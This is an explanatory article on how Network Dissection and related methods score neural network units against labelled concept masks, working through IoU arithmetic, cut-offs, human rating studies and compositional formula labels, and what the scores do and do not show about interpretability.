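# Concept alignment scores for neural network units: what they measure and whether they predict useful explanations

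## What is a network unit, and what could make it interpretable?

A concept alignment score measures how closely the activity of one part of a neural network matches a concept that people have labelled, such as "car" or "grass". Researchers compute such scores because an algorithm sets a network's millions of numerical weights, and people have to find out afterwards what any one part has come to do. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known score, for networks that process photographs. For each part of a layer, it compares the places in an image where the part is active with the places where people have marked a concept. The paper calls the result a measure of interpretability. People want several things from an interpretable part, and a part may have some of them without the others, so whether the score measures interpretability depends on which of these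 one wants.

### From a photograph to an activation map

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the layer before into a new set of numbers. The smallest working part is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁ … xₙ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple function, very often one that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

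a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when a is high. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

Network Dissection deals with convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image, so each filter produces a grid of activations called an activation map. The filter and its map together are called a channel.

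VGG-16 is a convenient network for following one picture. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected a copy that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and the scene-trained version in *Predicting eye movement patterns from fMRI responses to natural scenes* takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The network halves the width and height of its maps between groups of layers. It does this four times before the last group, where each map is 14 by 14. Each of the map's 196 values stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so it represents the photograph as 512 of these maps.

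Each of the 512 channels has a filter that computes a value at 196 positions. At each position, the filter takes a three-by-three patch of cells from all 512 maps in the layer below, multiplies those 4,608 numbers by its 4,608 weights and adds the results. In a street scene, a parked car at the lower left that is 96 pixels wide and 48 high covers about six cells by three in the channel's map. If the channel is a good car detector, those 18 values are high and the other 178 are near zero. Enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it, the map then shows a bright smudge on the car.

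A cell's value can depend on pixels well outside its own square. In a smaller network of the same general kind, each cell of the last pooled layer has a theoretical receptive field of 195 by 195 pixels out of 227 by 227, according to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013). The region that affects the value in practice is smaller, averaging about 72 pixels across for the last pooled layer of a scene classifier, according to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). That is still large enough for a high value "on the car" to come partly from the road beneath it.

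Here a unit is any part of a network that gives one activation value per input, or one map of values per image, so a whole channel counts as one unit. Some authors instead count every cell of a map as a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broader definition that admits any single-valued function of the network's input. This includes directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units, such as 0.8 times one activation plus 0.6 times another. A single neuron is the direction with weight one on itself and zero on everything else. The full set of single neurons is the neuron basis, one of many possible sets of axes for describing the same activity.

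### Concepts, masks and the images used for probing

Researchers who study units treat a concept simply as a label that people can apply to an input or to part of it, and leave aside philosophers' disagreements about what concepts are. For images, the label usually comes with a concept mask, the set of pixels that people have marked as showing it. In the street scene, the mask for "car" is the car's silhouette, and the mask for "wheel" is two small discs inside that silhouette.

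Bau, Zhou and colleagues combined masks from several existing image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Textures and scenes have no outline, so their labels cover the full image. The compilers merged synonyms, except for 29 that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn masks used for scoring with masks from a segmentation model trained to outline 1,825 concepts. This makes large-scale scoring easier, but the model's mistakes carry over into the scores.

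Broden is a probing dataset, meaning a set of labelled inputs on which researchers test a unit. A probing dataset usually differs from the data used to train the network, which can make a match more impressive. The scene classifier in the 2020 paper was trained on photographs with labels like "airfield", "hangar" and "runway". None of the photographs was labelled "airplane", and not every photograph of these scenes contains one. Unit 150 still came to respond to airplanes. With a cut-off on that unit's peak activation alone, the researchers could separate airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

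The gap is also a problem because a unit's label can change with the probing dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using two different parts of Broden. For 60 of them, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one part and "horse" with the other, and neuron 257 was labelled "tent" and then "bus". The network was the same both times, but the mix of pictures changed. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of one part and 0.5% of the other.

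Something similar happens with text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences all began with a date, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns. The researchers judged the patterns by eye and had no masks, so the result does not carry over directly to Network Dissection. Still, "a car unit" always means "a car unit on these images", though people tend to leave out that qualification.

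### Units with several meanings

Some units are hard to interpret partly because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a quality that cats and cars share and found none. Images optimised to excite the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

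If single neurons mix meanings, other directions in a layer's activity might separate them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to find such directions. It represents the layer's activity using a handful of active features from a large learned set, then reconstructs the activity from those features alone. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning, even when individual neurons have several.

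Researchers still study neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a certain class of neurons in language models gives as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used human participants to compare neurons with learned features. In November 2026 *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of network internals, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. With so many explanations, someone has to judge whether they are good, and a score is the obvious way to do it.

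### Four things "interpretable" can mean

InceptionV1 has a neuron in one of its middle layers that Olah and colleagues call a car detector. Its weights favour wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. Someone who calls such a unit interpretable could have any of these in mind:

1. Its activity matches a labelled concept. The unit is active on the pixels that people marked as "car" and mostly inactive elsewhere.
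2. People can predict when it fires. Given the word "car", or a few example images, a person can look at a new photograph and tell whether the unit will respond.
3. The network relies on it for that concept. With the unit switched off, the network does worse on outputs that depend on cars, and not equally worse on everything.
4. Knowing about it helps to explain or change an output. A user understands better why the network called a picture "garage", or an engineer alters the answer by altering the unit.

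Concept alignment scores measure only how well a unit matches a concept. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues defined interpretability as alignment with a set of concepts that people understand, and noted that this differs from how useful a layer is for telling classes apart. But "interpretability" has a broader meaning in everyday use, so it is easy to take a high score as a good sign about prediction, reliance and usefulness too.

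A car unit could match its concept without the network relying on it. Later layers might give it weights close to zero, or many other units might carry the same information. For example, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) notes that Network Dissection linked up to 37 units in one network to "airplane", so losing one of them may change nothing. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Comparing masks tests only the first condition. Researchers usually test the second by switching the unit off, which is called ablation.

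A network can also rely on units for a concept that none of them matches well, and Olah and colleagues describe a case close to this. In InceptionV1, the layer after the clean car detector has no equally clean one and spreads the car information over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. None of these neurons would score well against car masks, because dogs cause most of their activity. But if later layers recover "car" from the mixture, switching off the group should make the network worse at recognizing cars.

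A unit's concept score can overstate or understate how well people can predict its responses. On a probing dataset full of traffic with almost no cats, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts could get a respectable score for "car", but a person who trusted that label would mispredict its response to every cat. A channel that fired only on the left side of cars would be easy to predict after a few examples. But Broden has no concept of a left side, so the channel would be scored against masks of whole cars, and every right half it ignored would lower its score. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, concede that a unit for the corner of a room would go undetected because the dataset lacks that concept, and that a unit for something very specific, like the leg of a wooden stool, would get a low score for "chair".

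Usefulness is the hardest of the four to pin down, partly because the step from a label to an explanation looks so small. Zhou and colleagues took that step by putting a simple linear classifier on top of a network's last units. The classifier's score for a class is a sum of terms, each a unit's activity times a weight. The largest terms show which units contributed most, and the labels from Network Dissection describe those units in words. For example, a picture classed as "gardening" gets "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". Each term is exactly what the unit added to the score, but if "plate" is a poor description of what activated the unit, the explanation is misleading even though the numbers are correct. Zhou and colleagues offered these cases as illustrations and did not test whether they helped readers understand the classifier better.

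Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations with people, but these explanations described whole classes as weighted lists of concepts, not single units. Participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60.0% of the time with example images. Individual results varied by 24 to 30 percentage points around those averages, so the advantage is slight at best. Changing an output is a separate matter from predicting it, and the result can depend on context. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 units that matched "door" in an image generator. Doors appeared where a building could plausibly have one, but not in the sky or on a tree.

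There is a decent argument that the four should occur together anyway. Training favours whatever lowers the error, so if a network develops a clean car unit, that unit presumably helped to lower it. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained to colour in grey photographs, which never received colour as input, developed almost no units for colours. They concluded that units come to represent what the task requires. But a unit can also match a concept as a by-product. Zhou and colleagues watched one unit respond to roads early in training and only later to cars. Cars stand on roads, so at some point in between, the unit's activity presumably overlapped with car masks for reasons that had little to do with cars. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues raised the same doubt about a unit that activates on trees, which might reflect a spurious correlation or might have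 a causal role in how the network handles trees.

Every combination above is possible, and reasoning alone cannot show how often each one occurs. Experiments are needed to test whether the score for how well a unit matches a labelled concept is related to whether people can predict the unit's behaviour, whether the network relies on the unit, and whether knowing about it is useful.

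## How is a unit scored against concept masks, and what does the number mean?

Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the area two shapes share by the total area they cover together. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that do not overlap score 0. In Network Dissection, one shape is the part of an image where a unit is strongly active, and the other is the concept mask. In effect, Bau and colleagues measure how well each unit outlines each concept, as if it had been built to do so. The score is easy to misread because it looks like a percentage of agreement. Depending on how common the concept is, a score of 0.04 can mean that either 8% or 81% of the unit's active area lies on the concept.

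### From activation maps to a score

The images and masks come from Broden. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, a follow-up that scores combinations of units, put its size at over 60,000 images. The concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
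| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

These counts add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197 without explaining the difference. Perhaps a word that names both an object and a part counts once in the total and twice in the table. A concept must appear in at least 10 images to be included. A typical scene appears in only 38, while a typical colour appears in nearly every image.

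The researchers run all the images through the network, without changing its weights, and record the unit's activation map for each one. The maps contain a range of values, so comparing them with yes-or-no concept masks requires a threshold that separates active from inactive. For each unit, the researchers set the threshold at the value that its activations exceed at 0.5% of positions across all maps. Every unit is therefore active equally often, whether its activations are weak or strong.

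In the last layer of VGG-16, each map has 196 cells, so 60,000 images give about 11.8 million positions. The unit is active at about 59,000 of them, or roughly one per image. The parked car in the earlier street scene covered 18 cells, so the unit can cover about 3,300 cars of that size. If the images contain more, even a perfect car detector has to leave some of them unmarked.

The map is much coarser than the mask, so Bau and colleagues enlarge it with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the values in the nearest cells. They then apply the threshold. Zhou and colleagues concede that the enlarged map can be a few pixels out of place, because a unit may respond to something off-centre in the region it receives input from. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, adds that coarse maps lower the score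 and that IoU penalises errors on small objects more than errors on large ones. A car wheel 16 pixels across is about as big as one cell of a 14-by-14 map, so even a unit that detects wheels perfectly can mark it only with a blurred patch.

There are now two sets of pixels for each image x: the active ones, M(x), and the ones labelled with the concept, L(x). The score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

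The bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. The upper sum counts pixels that are both active and labelled, and the lower sum counts pixels that are active, labelled or both. The division comes last, after adding up over the images. With two small images, it works like this:

| | Active pixels | Concept pixels | Shared | In either | Shared ÷ either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 0.43 |
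| Image B | 10 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 0.11 |
| Both | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.25. Averaging the two images' own scores would give 0.27, because an average counts both images equally, while pooling gives more weight to image B, which has the larger combined area. Pooling can also include images that have neither activity nor the concept, since they add nothing to either sum, while their own scores would be zero divided by zero.

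The choice of images matters more than the order of adding and dividing. Nobody outlined cars in Broden's texture photographs, so if a car unit responded to a car in one of them, the formula would wrongly count the response as a mistake. Bau and colleagues therefore include only images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Suppose image C has labelled objects but no car, and the unit is active on 20 of its pixels. Those pixels are real mistakes, so they add 20 to the lower sum, and the score falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

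Some later work excludes images that don't contain the concept, such as image C. Fong and Vedaldi do this, and so does *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the method to chest X-rays with eight diseases as the concepts. The score then stays at 0.25 however often the unit responds to images without a car. Two papers can therefore report the same IoU for units that differ greatly in how often they respond when the concept is absent.

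Every unit gets a score for every concept. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, they label it with the highest-scoring one. They then summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts among the labels. A layer with three airplane units, one grass unit and one unit below the cut-off has four detectors but only two unique ones. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still applies the 0.04 cut-off, in this case to learned directions in ResNet18, an image classifier, and reports 407 detectors for 269 different concepts.

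### What a given score can mean

Bau and colleagues do not work out which scores to expect from a good unit or a useless one. The figures below are calculated from their definition and are not a published result.

Let q be the share of pixels where the unit is active and p the share that the concept covers. If activity has nothing to do with the concept, the two overlap on a share qp of the pixels, and together they cover q + p − qp. The score expected by chance is therefore

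chance = qp / (q + p − qp)

Ecologists use the same ratio, called the Jaccard coefficient, to measure how often two species live in the same places. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that the formula gives the coefficient's expected value for two independent sets of presences and absences.

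There is also a highest possible score. The shared area cannot be larger than the smaller of the two shapes, and the combined area cannot be smaller than the larger one:

ceiling = min(p, q) / max(p, q)

Finally, a score s can be turned back into something easier to picture. If the shared area is i, then s = i / (q + p − i), so i = s(q + p) / (1 + s). Dividing by q gives the share of the unit's active area that lies on the concept:

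share on concept = s(1 + p/q) / (1 + s)

With q at 0.5%, as in Network Dissection, the results are:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Score by chance | Highest possible score | Active area on the concept at a score of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 81% |
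| 20% | 0.0049 | 0.025 | cannot occur |

The chance score never exceeds q, so it stays below 0.005, and any detector scores at least eight times the chance score. Luck is a poor explanation for such a score on a common concept. Chung and colleagues also derive the spread of chance scores. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the sample has 10,000 independent pixels, a score of 0.04 is more than 12 standard deviations above chance. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, but Broden has billions of pixels. Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the chance score from the observed one, which would reduce 0.04 to about 0.035 in this example.

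Scoring above chance is still weak evidence that a unit detects a concept, because some objects tend to appear together in photographs. A unit that responds to road surfaces near vehicles could easily score above chance on "car".

Because of this ceiling, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot have a detector. Even a unit that was active only on that concept would score less than 0.04. A concept that covers less than 0.02% cannot have one either, since most of the unit's active area would have to lie elsewhere. Colours are close to the upper limit. Every pixel has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and a unit needs 74% of its active area on that colour to be called a detector. A scene with 38 images, out of roughly 18,000 with scene labels, covers about 0.2%, and a unit needs only 5.5% of its active area on that scene to be called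 a detector.

Comparing scores for concepts of different sizes therefore requires knowing those sizes. Bau and colleagues report a unit that scores 0.069 for "sky" in a network trained to solve image puzzles. If sky covers 5% of the pixels, even this low score means that 71% of the unit's active area is on sky. For a concept that covers only 0.5% of the pixels, the same score would mean 13%.

All of this assumes that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the images used for the score. Bau and colleagues fix that share over the whole of Broden, and it can be quite different within one category, most clearly for textures. With 47 textures and an average of 140 images each, only about 6,600 images are used to score a texture, roughly a tenth of the dataset. A unit active only in those images would be active on about 5% of their pixels. Each texture fills its whole image, so it covers about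 2% of this smaller set. The chance score for such a unit is then 0.015 instead of 0.004, and the unit needs only 5 or 6% of its active area on the texture to pass, instead of 20%. Texture labels may therefore be easier to get than the standard threshold suggests.

Changing the activity threshold changes the scores in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues tried values between 0.25% and 4% on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. With looser thresholds, more units received labels for colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched "painting" and another matched "horse", but both matched "brown" best when the threshold was loose. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer a tight threshold, which brings out what is specific to each unit.

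Part of the shift is probably arithmetic, because the highest possible score depends on the threshold and on how common the concept is. Suppose brown covers 10% of the pixels and horses cover 0.5%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the highest possible scores are 0.05 for brown and 1 for horse. With a threshold of 4%, they are 0.40 and 0.125. At the 4% threshold, a unit with no connection to brown would score about 0.03 for it by chance, so passing a cut-off of 0.04 would be very weak evidence that a unit detects brown.

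Comparisons between the group's own papers have a milder version of this problem. In 2020 Bau and colleagues raised the active share from 0.5% to 1% but kept the cut-off at 4%. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a unit now passes with 23% of its active area on the concept, where it previously needed 42%. Detector counts from 2017 and 2020 are therefore not directly comparable. The larger list of concepts and the different source of masks also affect the comparison.

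Without a limit on activity, the cut-off can become meaningless. Schwalbe noticed this with Fong and Vedaldi's method, which trains a combination of units to outline each concept. Its average scores for parts of objects were below 0.05, and Schwalbe points out that marking every pixel of every image as the concept can produce such scores. A mask that covers everything has an IoU equal to p, which can be around 5% in images that all contain the part. No unit in Network Dissection can mark every pixel, because the threshold limits each unit to 0.5% of the positions.

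### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben calls the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. Freiesleben also notes that even the best example they show has an IoU of only about 30%, and that in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. It is fair to criticize the lack of an explanation, because nothing in the definition requires 0.04 and a different cut-off would have changed the number of detectors.

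The size of the number is a weaker argument, at least for common concepts. Freiesleben describes a unit at the cut-off as highlighting the same regions as people in 4% of cases, but IoU measures how much two areas overlap, not how often they match. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that 42% of the unit's active area falls inside the concept mask.

The best example, a ResNet-152 unit that scores 0.293 for "train", also looks better on closer inspection. If trains cover 0.5% of the pixels, 45% of the unit's active area is on trains, and the unit is active on 45% of the train area. If trains cover 1.7%, 0.293 is about the highest possible score, and nearly all of the active area is on trains. The paper does not report how much area trains cover, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.7%, or below 0.5%.

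For another comparison, the segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020, which was trained specifically to outline things, has a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. The comparison is rough, since the model handles hundreds of classes, many of them presumably rare, and has no limit on how many pixels it may mark. Still, it would be odd to expect much more than 30% from a single unit not trained to outline anything.

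Freiesleben's complaint is much stronger for rare concepts. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit at the 0.04 cut-off has 92% of its active area outside the concept. The overlap is still about 15 times what chance would give, so the unit has some connection to the concept. But calling it a "detector" overstates that connection, and the rest of its activity may follow a different pattern. One GoogLeNet unit among the 2017 examples scores 0.152 for "dog" but also responds to horses. Another scores 0.144 for "airplane" and responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Both scores are far above the cut-off, yet someone who saw only the labels would not know about the horses or the ellipsoids.

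Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors do detect buses. They showed such units from three networks 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Of these photographs, 300 belonged to one of the three bus classes. For each unit, they counted the bus photographs among the 100 that activated it most. A random 100 would contain 0.3 bus photographs on average.

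In VGG-16, the results follow the IoU closely:

| IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 most activating photographs |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53 |
| 0.15 | 45 |
| 0.08 | 24 |
| 0.07 | 19 |
| 0.06 | 12 |
| 0.04 | 12 |
| 0.04 | 8 |

At the cut-off, about one photograph in ten shows a bus, which is about 30 times the rate in the whole collection. The pattern is much less regular in GoogLeNet. In the version trained on scenes, four units with the same IoU of 0.11 have 2, 5, 14 and 41 photographs of buses among their top 100. In the version trained on objects, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" has none.

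No unit in any of the three networks reached 60. Gale and colleagues conclude that the name "object detector" is unjustified, although they admit that where to draw the line is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some level of activation, a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

Their test differs somewhat from the one the units originally passed. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background of a picture of something else counts as an error. The test also does not measure where in the picture the unit is active. But these problems are unlikely to explain counts as low as 2 or 5.

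The result is compatible with the 85.6% accuracy of the airplane unit from 2020, whose IoU was only 0.09. A unit can carry a lot of information about a rare object even if most of the images it responds to don't contain that object. The accuracy figure gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, but only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit were right about 85.6% of the airplanes and 85.6% of everything else, then in a collection with that mix only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show an airplane.

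Bau and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They write that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable, though they do not report the counts for other cut-offs. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, which adopts a cut-off of 0.04 for X-rays, similarly argues that the number of detectors depends on the cut-off but that what matters is how models compare.

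This is a good answer for Bau and colleagues' main purpose, which was comparing networks. If two networks are tested on the same images, with the same concepts and the same activity threshold, the concept sizes are the same for both, so a strange cut-off is equally strange for both. The answer does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit deserves its label, because there is no second network to compare it with. It also does not cover comparisons between categories. If a layer has many object detectors and few colour detectors, part of the reason may be that a unit needs far more of its active area on a colour than on an object to pass.

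The ranking of the networks depends on how one counts detectors. By number of unique detectors, Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first, then DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Dividing by the number of units in the layer puts VGG first. They prefer the plain count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers. But a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept at any cut-off, and they list the count's possible bias towards large networks among the method's limitations.

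### Do people accept the labels?

A more direct way to judge the procedure is to show people the labels and ask whether they fit. Bau and colleagues did this for all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They were asked whether a given phrase described most of those regions, and answered yes or no.

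For comparison, the researchers used descriptions that people had written for the same units in an earlier study. According to Zhou and colleagues, three people described each unit in a short phrase, and the researchers kept the most common description, or the most confident one if the three disagreed. Other raters then checked that description, and a unit counted as interpretable only if its description passed. In the main test, raters saw the human descriptions and the Network Dissection labels in mixed order, without knowing which were which.

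| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human figures show how much agreement is realistic, since not everyone in a second round agreed with descriptions that had passed one check. The automatic labels are 20 percentage points behind at conv5 and 45 points behind at conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the units in that layer well. The same problem occurs in conv4, where one unit has the label "crosswalk" but people described it as "horizontal lines". The label is understandable because crosswalks consist of stripes, but it would mislead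 anyone who used it to predict how the unit responds to a window blind.

Zhou and colleagues also break the results down by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units, compared with 90% of the human descriptions. For scene units, the labels did slightly better than the human descriptions, at 86% compared with 81%, though there were only 21 such units. Labels for the 23 texture units did worst, at 39% compared with 96%. Texture labels are also the ones that a unit may get with only a small part of its active area on the concept, which might explain some of the gap. The vocabulary is another possible reason, and the data do not separate the two explanations.

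The percentages apply only to units that people could already describe. At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of all 256 units in the layer. The same calculation gives 22% at conv1. Raters did not judge labels for the remaining units. Some of those labels might have been acceptable, but a label seems unlikely to describe most of a unit's highlighted regions when people found no description that did.

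The check also covers only the strongest responses, so raters could approve "car" for the unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts if its top 15 images all showed cars. Bau and colleagues report the ratings by layer, and Zhou and colleagues also report them by type of concept, but neither paper breaks them down by IoU. It is therefore unknown whether raters rated the labels of units at 0.20 higher than those of units at 0.05, or whether the labels become noticeably worse below the 0.04 cut-off.

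## What do richer labels and wider activation ranges add?

A unit can score low for every concept in Broden because nothing coherent drives it or because the right label is missing from the list, as with the unit for horizontal lines that got the label "crosswalk". The score is the same either way, so since 2020 researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by combining existing labels, adding new ones, and looking at activations below the top 0.5%. Most of these changes raise IoU, but it is less clear that they improve the descriptions, because a search with more options tends to find a closer match even when there is little to find.

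### Combining labels into formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe each unit with a logical formula instead of a single word. "A OR B" covers pixels with at least one of the labels, "A AND B" covers pixels with both, and "NOT A" covers pixels outside A's mask. Each formula produces a new mask, so its IoU with the unit's active area can be computed in the usual way.

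One of their formulas is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In an invented example, an image has ten pixels and a unit is active on pixels 1 to 5. Pixels 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 are labeled "water", pixels 4 and 8 are labeled "river", and pixels 6, 7, 9 and 10 are labeled "blue".

| Formula | Pixels covered | Shared with the unit | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
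| water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

Adding "river" to the label brings in one active pixel and one inactive pixel, which is a net gain at this score. Adding "NOT blue" removes two inactive pixels without removing any active ones.

Mu and Andreas use beam search because there are far too many formulas to try all of them. They score all single concepts and keep the ten best. They combine each of these with every other concept, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length. They ran this search with 1,105 concepts on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas raised it only slightly more.

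The best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with a three-concept formula and 0.17 with a ten-concept one. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and several similar places, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the closest single label. Formulas also distinguish units that shared a label. Fifteen units were labelled "pool table" when only single concepts were allowed, but with three concepts 97% of the labels in the layer were unique.

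Mu and Andreas then examined 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 had a coherent meaning and that 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the coherent units, about a fifth of all 128, the words in the formula have no obvious connection, but the pictures do. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the common element is vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. These judgements are subjective, and people are good at finding a common theme in almost any list, so it would have been useful to see how many random lists they would also judge coherent.

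### When is a longer formula only a better fit?

The best formula of up to ten concepts cannot score lower than the best single concept, since the single concept is one of the candidates. Low scores are also easy to improve. Suppose a formula shares i pixels with the unit and their combined area is u. Joining another concept with OR adds a active pixels and b inactive ones, so the new score is (i + a) / (u + b). This is higher than i/u whenever

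a / b > i / u

When the score is 0.06, adding a concept raises it if the concept brings in more than 6 active pixels for every 100 inactive ones. A concept with no connection to the unit brings in about 0.5 per 100, so most irrelevant concepts would lower the score. But a weak connection is enough to raise it, for example when the concept often appears in the same kind of room as what the unit detects.

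The search also tests so many formulas that some can match a unit by chance. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) reports that ordinary beam search computed the IoU of about 54,000 formulas per unit in a test with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam of five. Chance matches are most likely for rare concepts, because a few photographs can decide whether adding a concept with only ten images improves the score.

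A held-out test would show how much of the gain is real. Researchers would search for the formula on half of the images, then score both the formula and the best single label on the other half. If the formula for unit 106 still led "bullring" by about 0.12, it would be a better description of the unit. Most of that lead would disappear if the extra terms had only fitted accidents of the first half. The same test could check individual terms, for example whether the unit really ignores football fields or the few in the dataset are just unusual. Mu and Andreas do not report such a split for their image results, so it is unknown how much of the 68% gain would remain.

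In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also use geometry to argue that a group of units can perfectly separate a concept from everything else in a dataset and still be active in large regions where the dataset has no examples. A perfect match on the dataset is therefore weak evidence that the units will match the concept on new inputs in those regions.

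Splitting one dataset has a similar weakness, because objects that tend to appear together in one half also tend to do so in the other. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, avoid this by using an image generator to make new images for each candidate label and measuring how often these strongly activate the neuron. One neuron in ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, both based on the images that activated it most. Images generated for "curly dense coat" strongly activated the neuron 98% of the time, compared with 26% for "small round beards".

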